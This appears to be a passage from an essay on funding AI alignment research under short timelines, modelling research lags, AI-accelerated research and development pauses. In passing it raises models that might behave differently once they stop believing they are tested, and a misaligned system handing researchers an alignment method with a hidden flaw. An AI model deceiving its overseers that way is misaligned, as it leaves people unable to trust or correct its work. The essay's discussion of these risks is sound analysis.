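A funder who is unsure about timelines can average over them. If 2, 5 and 25 years are equally likely, research with a median lag of 20 years has a 27% chance of being in time, and nearly three-quarters of that chance comes from the 25-year case. Funding slow research is therefore mostly a bet that timelines are long. It may be a good bet, especially if few other funders are making it.

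### Whether AI labour shortens the wait

If AI speeds up research, old lags may be a poor guide to new ones. But AI speeds up the development of more capable AI as well, and in the formula only the ratio of the available time to the lag matters. Suppose dangerous systems would be ten years away without any help from AI, and the median lag for some line of alignment research would be 20 years:

| What AI makes twice as fast | Years available | Median lag | Chance of use in time |
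|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 20 | 29% |
| Alignment research and AI development | 5 | 10 | 29% |
| AI development only | 5 | 20 | 16% |
| Alignment research only | 10 | 10 | 50% |

AI labour therefore helps only if it speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up everything else. METR's evidence is not encouraging on this point. As Lorica notes, much of it comes from tasks with clear answers, and how well it applies to more complicated work is unclear. Engineers can measure whether a model has become better at coding, but it is harder to measure whether the model would still behave well if it stopped believing it was being tested.

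AI systems such as Google's Cogentic proved a remarkable series of theorems in 2026. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so people can trust the result without trusting the system that found it. The mathematical parts of alignment, including the theory of debate and much of agent foundations, could benefit in the same way. MIRI's judgement in 2024 that such theory was too slow may now be out of date.

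AI could also shorten the time that ideas go unnoticed. An AI system that had read both neuroscience and AI safety might have suggested sparse coding sooner. But a faster search through old knowledge will also turn up dangerous uses, as Claude's attack on lattice cryptography shows. Reading could not have shortened some other delays, such as Mojica's wait for larger databases of DNA.

Companies may end up relying on AI for alignment research whether or not it is ready. In Patel's interview, Christiano expects better training methods to help with the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He says the hope is that AI systems will work out the rest during a period of very rapid progress. Lifland and colleagues doubt that companies are on track to align even the AI systems that would do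 this work. A misaligned system could produce a plausible method with a hidden flaw, and there may be no proof that a computer could check. People would need ways to judge the system's work before relying on it, and developing them is a practical project with an obvious impact story.

### Preparing questions for AI researchers

AI's speed at proving theorems supports a new argument for undirected research. If machines can soon answer any well-stated question, progress will be limited by the supply of good questions like Diffie and Hellman's, and people who investigate what confuses them may be good at finding these. On this view, Demski and Garrabrant would only have to state the problems in their theory of embedded agents precisely enough for AI systems to take over the research. That could be much quicker than turning the theory into a safety method themselves within five years.

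This defence holds only if there is a period in which AI is good at answering questions but still bad at choosing them. AI that could replace every human researcher at a company would presumably do both well, and if it arrives in 2027, that period may be short. If Tadepalli's sceptics are right that AI will struggle with vaguer kinds of work, the period could last many years, and human judgement about what to ask would stay valuable throughout.

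Preparing questions for AI researchers is also an impact story, and it can be tested. A theorist who claims to be doing this can write some questions down and give them to current models. If the models make progress that the theorist finds useful, that supports the claim. If nobody can state the questions clearly enough to try, the work isn't ready for AI researchers yet, and its funder should think of it as ordinary slow research.

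### What slower development would change

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until their security and alignment are good enough to continue. Lifland and colleagues would like the whole industry to pause and governments to then reach an international agreement.

A short pause would do little for slow research. In the model, a sixth year raises the chance from 16% to 19% when the median lag is 20 years, and from 58% to 65% when it is four. Five extra years would raise these chances to 29% and 82%. The slow research's chance would nearly double, but the faster research would still gain more percentage points. Only a delay of decades would restore anything like the conditions in which Fermat and Hegemann worked.

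A pause might also help if companies stopped making models more capable but let researchers keep using the existing ones. AI labour could then speed up alignment without bringing the deadline closer. In the last row of the table above, which covers this case, the chance rises to 50%.

If AI development were paused for a long time, somebody would have to be ready to use that time. Training a theorist takes years, and a research group that has broken up is hard to put back together. A funder who thinks a long pause has even a 10% chance of happening has some reason to keep a few slow projects going until then.

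### What is left of Flexner's conclusion

Flexner's conclusion that nobody should demand impact stories does not hold for alignment funders. They gain little from most discoveries outside their field and may lose from some. If they have only five years, most research with a 20-year lag will come too late, even if it is good. A funder could accept his conclusion only by expecting very long timelines or believing that a deep discovery is worth dozens of practical ones. Even then, the funder would want to ask who might misuse the result.

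The case for exempting a share of the work from the demand for impact stories is weaker than it was for Flexner's scientists, but it still holds because nobody can rule out the longer forecasts. The share should shrink as a funder's timelines do. It should also go mainly to people who are curious about AI systems, or about alignment problems they can state precisely, since their unexpected findings are the most likely to be useful for alignment. A funder who is sure the crucial year is 2027 has almost no reason to pay for slow research, but can still let people spend an afternoon on an odd question, as Betley did.

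A fixed goal and a deadline hardly affect the argument against ranking projects by their impact stories. They make a bad choice more harmful, but they don't make anyone better at predicting which project will succeed. If Karikó's reviewers had been in a hurry, they would have been just as wrong about mRNA. With a deadline, though, funders can also compare how soon each researcher expects to find out whether the idea works.
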